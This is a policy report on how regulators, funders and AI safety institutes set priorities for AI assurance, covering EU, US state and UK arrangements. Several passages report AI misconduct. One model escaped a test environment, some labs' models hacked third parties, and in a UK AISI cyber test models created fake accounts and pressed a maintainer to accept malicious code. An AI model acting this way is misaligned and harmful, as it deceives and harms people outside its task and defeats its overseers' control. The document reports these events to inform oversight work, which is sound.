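# How regulators, philanthropic funders and AI safety institutes set priorities for AI assurance

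## What AI assurance is and who produces it

AI assurance is the work of finding out whether an AI system is trustworthy enough for a stated use, and of giving the evidence to the people who have to rely on the system. The term comes from accountancy, where an outsider examines a company's books so that investors don't have to take the company's word for them. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. Measuring means gathering data on how a system behaves. Evaluating means comparing those data with a benchmark or a legal requirement and working out what risks follow. Communication can range from an internal dashboard to a public certificate. The government calls the goal "justified trust", meaning confidence based on evidence.

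People use the same assurance terms for a bank's mortgage software and for a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available). Regulators, philanthropic funders and government safety institutes each make some of the decisions about which systems to examine and for which dangers, and the companies that build the models make many of the others.

### From a claim to a decision

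Suppose a company preparing to release a frontier model wants to say that the model is safe with respect to biological weapons. "Safe" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that, with its safeguards switched on, the model gives a person without biological training no substantial help towards making a dangerous pathogen beyond what that person could find with a search engine.

Next comes evidence. The company could recruit people without training, give half of them the model and the other half only the web, and set both groups tasks that stand in for steps in laboratory work. Testers call the gap between the two groups' scores "uplift". Good practice for measuring it is still in draft. On 24 November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), asked the public to comment on a first version.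 ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new term for AI.)

People outside the company then check its work. They might run their own tests or look for weak points in the company's study. They might ask whether the participants had enough time to learn to use the model well, whether the study used the version that will go on sale, and whether anyone seriously tried to get round the safeguards.

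Last, someone uses the result. The company releases the model, adds safeguards or holds the model back. It may follow a safety framework, a written policy that commits a developer in advance to what it will do if a model crosses a risk threshold. An exercise that could not have changed anyone's plans, whatever its result, may have been good research, but it was of little use as assurance.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. A careful study can support a claim so narrow that a buyer learns almost nothing from it. A sound result can also stop applying once the model goes into a product. The UK government distinguishes models, such as GPT-4, from systems, such as ChatGPT, the product built around that model. Partnership on AI, in *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, argues that assurance matters most at the system level and has to continue throughout the system's life.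 On that view, the company's uplift study is only a start, because nobody in the study had laboratory software and another firm may connect the model to such software the week after release.

### Evaluations, audits, certificates and accreditation

An evaluation, such as the uplift study, is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does when someone attacks or misuses it. An audit uses criteria from outside the test, such as a company policy, a technical standard or a law, and often examines the company's conduct as well as its software. The UK government gives the example of a firm that has trained a model to sift job applicants. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the firm's staff, asks for data and access to the system, and finds that the model favours candidates from a certain area. This could amount to ethnic bias, since home addresses can correlate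 with ethnicity.

That audit includes an evaluation, and people in the field use the two words loosely. But the difference matters when a company announces that outsiders "evaluated" its model, because they may have run tests for a week without checking whether the company follows its own safety rules.

A certificate is an assessor's statement that a product or management process meets specified requirements, and it is valid only for a set period. Accreditation is an authorised body's statement that the assessor is competent and impartial. In Britain that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which would not certify an AI model itself but could accredit a firm that did. In late 2024, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, a report by the UK's technology department (DSIT), found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the country. DSIT's focus groups suggest that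 this gap matters to the public, because participants did not always want to understand assurance in depth and looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark.

All of these depend on agreed criteria. The UK government writes, "Without standards we have advice, not assurance". The auditor of the hiring model needs to know what counts as bias, how to measure it and how much of it is acceptable. Specialists can make progress on the first two questions, but the third is a judgement about what people should have to tolerate. Deciding what counts as "substantial" in the claim about pathogens requires the same kind of judgement. More testing will not settle such questions, so someone needs recognised authority to decide them.

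### Who can compel, who can pay and who can test

A regulator has legal power to set requirements or to enforce those a legislature has set, and a company that ignores it runs a legal risk. Britain leaves most AI regulation to existing regulators in their own fields. Its data protection regulator, for instance, has written guidance on how data protection rules apply to AI.

A philanthropic funder, typically a foundation or a rich donor, can pay for assurance work, such as a university team's uplift study that no company would commission. But it cannot make a developer hand over the model or make anyone act on the findings.

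Safety institutes can test AI models. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) examined the earliest institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, and found that they were technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), still cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. The American institute works through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

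In July 2026, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to a letter from Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. Neither institute could order Moonshot to act on this finding, which shows the limits of testing alone. Khanna wrote that the same model escaped from a testing environment in August.

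In US car safety, by contrast, one agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) compares this with the voluntary pact of September 2026, under which President Trump asked AI companies to police themselves. The European Union is closer to the car model. Its AI Office regulates the AI market across the Union, but it also has a safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models, so Araujo and colleagues treat it separately from the first AI safety institutes.

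Other organisations do much of the daily work of assurance. Developers hold the models and can test them before anyone else does, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* includes them among those who can carry out assurance. Private auditors sell checks. DSIT counted 524 suppliers in the British assurance market, many of them AI developers. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, bring industry and academics together to agree the criteria. Academics and charities also develop methods. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research charity, wrote a template that healthcare organisations can use to assess an algorithm's effects before they give it patients' data.

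### Why anyone has to set priorities

Testing is expensive and slow, so not everybody can test everything, and it matters how the work is divided. Skilled people are scarce. The UK government cites a 2023 survey of more than 500 people by an association of privacy professionals, in which 31% named a complete lack of qualified AI governance staff as a key challenge. The figure is old and covers governance staff in general; people who can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risk are presumably scarcer. Access is also limited, and DSIT found that limited information about new models holds back the supply of outside assurance.

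Time may be the tightest constraint. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model, which stays on its own servers, but cannot recall an open one that thousands of people have copied. Testers who discover a dangerous ability at the frontier therefore have perhaps half a year before it is freely available, and a team that spends those months on cyber attack cannot also spend them on biology.

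Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the capacity to check AI is falling further behind what AI can do, and calls this gap "verification asymmetry". Taylor, who set up the US centre that became CAISSI and now runs an AI company, cites a series of disclosures in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked into third parties' systems during testing. Testers now need secure containment as well as good questions, which makes each test more expensive.

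Public bodies and charities have a reason to fund AI assurance because evidence about safety benefits people who did not pay for it. Scarcity alone would not be a sufficient reason, since markets routinely ration scarce things. Once someone has shown that a type of safeguard fails, every developer, government and user can use the finding at no extra cost, and whoever paid for the work has no practical way to charge them. Economists call such evidence a public good. For the uplift study, most of the people a pathogen would kill are not the company's customers. The company would pay for the whole study and bear the embarrassment of a bad result, but get only a small share of the benefit. It therefore has reason to fund less of this evidence than people collectively would want.

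The argument has limits, because plenty of assurance is worth its price to the buyer. A bank that checks its mortgage software is protecting its own money, and Britain's hundreds of suppliers evidently have customers. The argument predicts that companies will buy more assurance against failures that would hurt them than against failures that would hurt other people. DSIT's findings fit that prediction fairly well. It found that most buyers want to protect their reputations, and that consumers' choices give companies no clear signal about which risks matter. But DSIT attributed the weak demand to poor understanding of the risks and of assurance itself, which calls for a different remedy. Better information can correct poor understanding, but a perfectly informed developer would still be paying for other people's safety. To change that, someone has to compel the company to pay or pay in its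 place.

Evidence also does the public little good if it isn't published. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the US centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. Some findings should stay secret, because a full account of how a model helps someone work with a pathogen would itself help them do it. But that hardly justifies withholding every result, and outsiders need to see a test to judge its quality.

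### The institutes since Bletchley

Governments began setting up AI testing institutes in 2023. Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. That month Britain also held the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, where governments signed a declaration that named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The United States also announced its own institute that November, and Japan followed in February 2024. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), whose members described themselves as technical organisations.

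After that, the word "safety" began to disappear. On 14 February 2025 Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute and gained a new team on criminal misuse. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, said its work would not change, and the institute's chair said it had focused on security from the start.

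The American change came in June 2025 and was more political. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network also changed its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

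According to the US Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, CAISI's latest name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. By early November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its six tasks are worded almost exactly as they were in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

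Changes in who oversees the institutes may matter more than changes in their names. In July 2026 the British government broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). In the United States, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office, when the centre had no permanent leader. Some critics fear the centre will soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money.

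### Six questions

Whether anyone examines the imagined model for biological risk, and whether the examination makes any difference, depends on arrangements that vary between countries and sometimes change from one month to the next. They differ in who, if anyone, requires the company to produce evidence, who gets access to the model before the public does, who runs the tests, and who pays for them. They also differ in who checks that the testers are competent and have no stake in the result, who has the authority to act if the result is bad, and whether they use it.

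## What regulators can require from AI developers

A legislature that wants evidence from AI developers about dangers such as an AI-assisted epidemic must decide which developers the law covers and which dangers they must examine. Someone must also decide how much risk is too much. The law must specify what evidence a developer owes, who receives it, and what happens to a developer that refuses or lies. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws for frontier models. All four let the developer decide, at least at first, how much risk is too much. They differ more in what the authorities can do if they disagree with the developer's decision.

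### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates AI systems according to how people use them. It also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and the heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the products other firms build on it.

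Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a general-purpose AI model is classified by default as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This figure measures how much computing went into the model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable, and it can adjust the threshold as training methods improve.

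*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists four duties for developers of these models. They must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

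These duties have applied since August 2025. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act. It postponed the main rules for many "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, but did not change the four duties for the most capable models.

### What the Code of Practice adds

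Because companies could interpret "state of the art" loosely, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, spells out a procedure for them to follow. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

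The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, are not listed. A company that doesn't sign still has the four duties if its model qualifies, but it has to persuade the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means.

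If the developer of the imagined model from the previous section has signed the Code, it must consider biological risk. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code singles out four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also list other possible dangers, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and determine which ones its model poses.

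For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might occur, gathers outside information such as records of past incidents, tests the model, and estimates the risk. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The developer must complete this process before putting the model on the EU market, and must run lighter tests during development at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. The duties apply to the model, but the developer must also consider software that others may foreseeably connect to it, which partly addresses Partnership on AI's concern about finished systems.

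The developer also decides what level of risk is acceptable. It defines a series of risk tiers in a Safety and Security Framework, explains why it chose them, and describes the safeguards it would need at each one. It must also estimate when its models will reach tiers that none of them has reached yet. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published a free template that covers all of this, but a company can complete the template and still choose a lax threshold.

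The timetable is meant to stop a company from choosing its threshold after it knows how its model performs. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and log the reasons for any later change. But by the two-week deadline, the company will probably have the results of its uplift study, and could write a tier that the model falls just below. The change log would at least let the AI Office notice if an established company did this, since its earlier framework would contain the old tier.

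As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises the rule, the company then bases its decision to release on its own finding that the risk is acceptable. The framework must disclose whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over that decision, but it doesn't have to give them any.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and must give those evaluators adequate access. That can include access to the model's internal activity, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators could use that version to find out what information about pathogens a model can provide when it doesn't refuse to answer.

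A developer does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is comparably safe to one that has already passed. This avoids repeating expensive work, but someone has to judge that the two models are alike. The second is when the developer has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. This exception could matter a good deal, because the model can go on sale without outside evaluation if every qualified team is busy.

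### How the AI Office can enforce the rules

*Article 88* of the EU AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. The AI Office has been able to evaluate models itself since 2 August 2026, the date given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* page. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so when a company's information is not enough to judge whether the company has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

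*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's source code and weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) when it evaluates the model. The Commission can also demand every level of access that the company's employees have, and can make the company switch off its logging so that the company can't see which questions the evaluators ask.

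The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership and staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement is sensible, but it may shrink an already small pool of qualified testers, because people who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them.

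If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request safeguards. The Commission can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The same maximum applies to a company that refuses access for an evaluation.

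A company gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings and can keep a model off the market based on an apparent breach. These powers would have little effect on an open model already in circulation.

The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over many of the AI systems that companies build on their own models. Its officials can enter offices, copy records, question staff and seal premises. These powers cover finished products such as chatbots, but for the underlying models the AI Office has to use its separate powers of evaluation and request.

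The preamble to the Omnibus notes that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A company that signs the Code and follows its procedure can therefore still be in breach of the Act. In principle, the AI Office could decide that a company's tier for biological risk was too lax to satisfy Article 55, even if the company had filled in its framework perfectly. It might be reluctant to do so, because the Commission has told signatories that the Code will bring them more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance, and overruling the thresholds they had filed would undermine that certainty.

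### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists its main duties. Certain developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

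The statute covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It applies the framework duty only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory with a very capable model and few customers would be exempt from the framework duty, though it would still have to publish a report at release.

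California also defines the risk more narrowly than the EU does. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The definition leaves out harmful manipulation, the fourth item on the EU's list.

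In the framework, a large developer describes how it identifies, reduces and governs these risks. It must include the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the statute does not set any. The bill digest on CalMatters refers to how a developer "approaches" incorporating national and international technical standards, so a developer must explain its approach but need not adopt any particular standard. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

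Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that the report at release must include the results of the developer's risk assessments and the extent to which the developer used third-party evaluators. A developer that used none would comply by truthfully saying so.

SB 53 is stronger on unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, a large developer must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models. This is valuable because a company can use a model in its own research long before selling it.

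California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). A developer can incur a penalty by failing to publish required documents, making a materially misleading statement, or not following its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles the Californian law. The trade publication The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that the state has opened registration for large frontier developers, which will have to publish safety frameworks. As in California, these are developers with revenue above $500 million. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services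 to oversee these companies.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and imposes similar framework duties. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In effect | Developers covered | Who sets the risk threshold | Outside check on the developer's evidence |
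|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Those with models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | The developer, but the AI Office can challenge the outcome | Independent evaluators under the Code, with two exceptions; the AI Office can run its own tests |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers above 10²⁶ operations; framework duty only above $500 million in revenue | The developer | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far it used third parties |
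| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in revenue | The developer | No audit duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The developer | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. A developer with annual sales of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million under the EU's rules. In California it would risk $1 million per violation, or about an hour's sales. It would still have reason to avoid a violation there, because a public finding that it misled people about safety could drive away customers and invite private lawsuits. But the direct financial pressure to run expensive tests comes mostly from the EU.

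### Who should set the threshold?

Developers began setting their own risk thresholds before any law required them to. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. By November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. The new laws largely made this practice compulsory and added penalties for noncompliance.

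One objection to letting companies set their own risk thresholds is that the level of danger the public faces would depend on a choice it had no part in. Suppose one company treats a model as dangerous if it doubles an amateur's chance of completing the laboratory tasks in the uplift study, while a competitor sets the threshold at a fivefold increase. Even if both companies test carefully and publish the results honestly, a model that triples the amateur's chance would need extra safeguards at the first company but could be sold without them at the second.

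The choice of threshold also affects how much evidence anyone gathers. If a company's lowest tier is far above what its model can do, a cheap automated test is enough to show that the model falls short, without a slow study with human participants. A tier close to the model's abilities requires much better evidence. A company that picks its own threshold therefore largely decides how much it spends on testing. Since it bears the cost of the tests and of any delay, it has a reason to set the threshold high.

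California's penalties may make this worse. The state can punish a company for breaking a promise in its framework, but the law sets no minimum for what the company has to promise. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise as little as possible and to word its promises so that they are hard to break. Publishing the framework puts pressure on the company to promise more, because journalists, customers and its own researchers can compare the framework with a competitor's. That pressure is weaker the more the company redacts.

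Defenders of the arrangement usually argue that regulators don't know enough to do better, and the evidence for this is fairly good. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to lay the groundwork for a standard set of risk tiers, and concluded that a complete set would require further work. NIST's methods for measuring biological uplift are still in draft. The numerical thresholds legislatures have set are for computing power and revenue, which are easy to count, and even the EU's and California's thresholds for computing power differ by a factor of ten.

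The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems relied on technical standards that didn't exist yet to show companies how to comply. The standards were late and member states were slow to set up national authorities, so the EU postponed the rules for hiring software and similar systems by 16 months. The duties for frontier models might not be in force today if they had depended on an agreed threshold for pathogens.

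Developers know more than officials about how to measure a model's abilities, which is a good reason to let them propose the tests. But they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept. In other industries, governments decide this. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Operators could then do the engineering needed to show that they met it.

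The comparison with nuclear power is limited because the risks from AI are harder to quantify. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails, and the Oxford group describes this kind of quantitative modelling as best practice in nuclear safety and aviation. But nobody can yet calculate with any confidence the probability that a particular AI model will lead to an epidemic. If a government set a tolerable probability now, neither the company nor the regulator could tell whether the model met it. The Oxford group recommends systematic qualitative modelling where risks cannot be quantified.

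However, a legislature can set a minimum without a number. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but courts regularly apply the word to doctors and carmakers, and it would have let someone other than the company judge whether the threshold was too lax. The ban was dropped during the governor's negotiations over the final law. Companies had an argument against it, since they would have learned what "unreasonable" meant only after a court case, perhaps following a disaster.

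The EU's arrangement seems the most defensible of those enacted so far. The company proposes and justifies a threshold, and an authority able to test the model can disagree. It also informs the regulator better than the American laws do, because the AI Office receives unredacted frameworks from every signatory and can see which company's tiers are out of line with the others. After reading a dozen frameworks and running some evaluations of their own, officials will find it harder to claim they know too little. But if the AI Office never challenges a threshold, the result in practice will be much the same as California's.

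### Acting without an AI law

A regulator with general powers can also demand evidence. In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the inquiry began that summer and that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October and that people at other AI companies had received such demands.

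The FTC can do this without a computing threshold or a list of catastrophic risks, because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. If the developer of the imagined model advertised that it gave amateurs no meaningful help with pathogens, the FTC could demand the uplift study behind the claim. It could also demand internal emails that SB 53's reports would not reveal, including any in which staff doubted the claim.

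FTC enforcement has serious gaps as a way of setting priorities for assurance. The agency investigates when its leaders choose to, so it produces no regular flow of evidence. If a company makes few claims about safety, the FTC has little to call deceptive. Consumer law is also better suited to privacy violations and fraud than to harm to people who never used the product. And the agency generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It more often obtains an order about future conduct and seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

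An investigation can affect a developer's priorities before it reaches any conclusion. The subpoenas are not findings that either company broke the law, but Axios reported that Anthropic expected the inquiry might bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The state laws may also make the FTC's work easier, since every published framework contains statements that the agency can compare with what the company did.

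Britain also has regulators with general powers, but it has no frontier AI statute. In July 2024 the incoming Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not yet passed a law to do this. The data protection regulator can ask how a company used personal data to train a model, but no British regulator is responsible for asking whether the model helps amateurs make pathogens. No British rule written for frontier models requires a developer to run an uplift study to find out. A parliamentary committee has listed such gaps.

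British users get some benefit from EU and Californian laws. A developer that tests a model for the EU market will usually sell the same model in Britain, and anyone in Britain can read a framework published under California law. But developers give the unredacted version to the EU under confidentiality rules, and the EU can withdraw a model only from its own market.

The case for the British approach is that a statute might sour relations with companies that now cooperate, and that a technical institute on good terms with them could learn more than an inspector with a warrant. This is plausible for developers that want to be seen as responsible, but less so for one that has something to hide, or that has no staff in Britain and little interest in the British government's opinion. The Seoul commitments have no legal force, so if a signatory broke them, the government could complain publicly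 and ask AISI to examine the model, but AISI would need the company's agreement to get access.

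## How safety institutes obtain models to test

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, get unreleased models because the companies that build them agree to share them. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the American institute test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, and other leading developers joined them in May 2026. The company and the institute agree on what the testers receive, how long they have, and what they may say afterwards, since no law sets these terms.

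### What the testers receive

The simplest form of access is an interface like the one that paying customers use. AISI could use this to check whether the imagined developer's model refuses to answer questions about pathogens, and how hard the refusals are to get round. But the testers need a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who got round them, or for a thief who copied its weights. Many safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests, and the company can easily switch these off for a particular tester. The model is also trained to refuse, and to remove that behaviour the company has to supply a differently trained version.

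Internal documents, such as a developer's full uplift study, save testers from repeating the developer's work. Some developers share such material. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given AISI versions of its models that do not refuse requests, unpublished details of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of its misuse-monitoring software.

An accident in July 2026 showed outsiders one of these arrangements in unusual detail. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that on 28 July AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It reviewed 122 runs of one cyber test and found that in 10 of them models had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos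 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Testers need the safeguards off to see what a model can do, so a company that agrees to this exposes itself and other internet users to risk.

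Testers usually hope for a few weeks with a model before its release. The James Madison Institute backed a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier for a window of about that length, and an American executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A short window favours testing for risks that are quick to measure. Automated cyber tests can fit into a month, but a study that recruits amateurs and sets them laboratory tasks probably can't, so testers who want to know about pathogens have to use quicker substitutes or rely on the company's own work.

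Institutes normally report their findings to the developer first, because it can fix the faults. What the public learns varies. In October 2026 AISI published its analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and Anthropic published a separate analysis in which it called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". In the United States, officials directed CAISSI, then called CAISI, to stop publishing its reports. Gizmodo names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. His White House office was involved in most of what happened next.

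### How American testing came to control releases

In May 2026 the White House was considering a formal review of all new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model before its release but have no power to block it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), follows that approach on paper. It opens by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

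*New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, describes an order that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified benchmark of cyber ability. A model that crosses a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would share such models early. Because the benchmark measures only cyber ability, a model could be very dangerous in biology and still fall outside the framework.

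By its own terms, the order creates no mandatory licence. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that it could not lawfully have created one, because the president would have needed a statute to support it and the order invoked none. The journal expected the courts to block any attempt to impose one.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The ban forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the decision. It called the decision arbitrary because the government had not based it on a formal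 test or agreed threshold.

The legal basis was also shaky. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, this is a poor fit for access to an AI model. The Commerce Department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the category that would have covered model weights.

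The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites a source who said that both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

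OpenAI agreed, and confirmed the arrangement on 26 June, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the company objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems, among others. It called its agreement a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks. OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products, so it had an obvious reason to accept the request, whether or not the law required it to. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued the same day that the voluntary order had become an involuntary system of preapproval.

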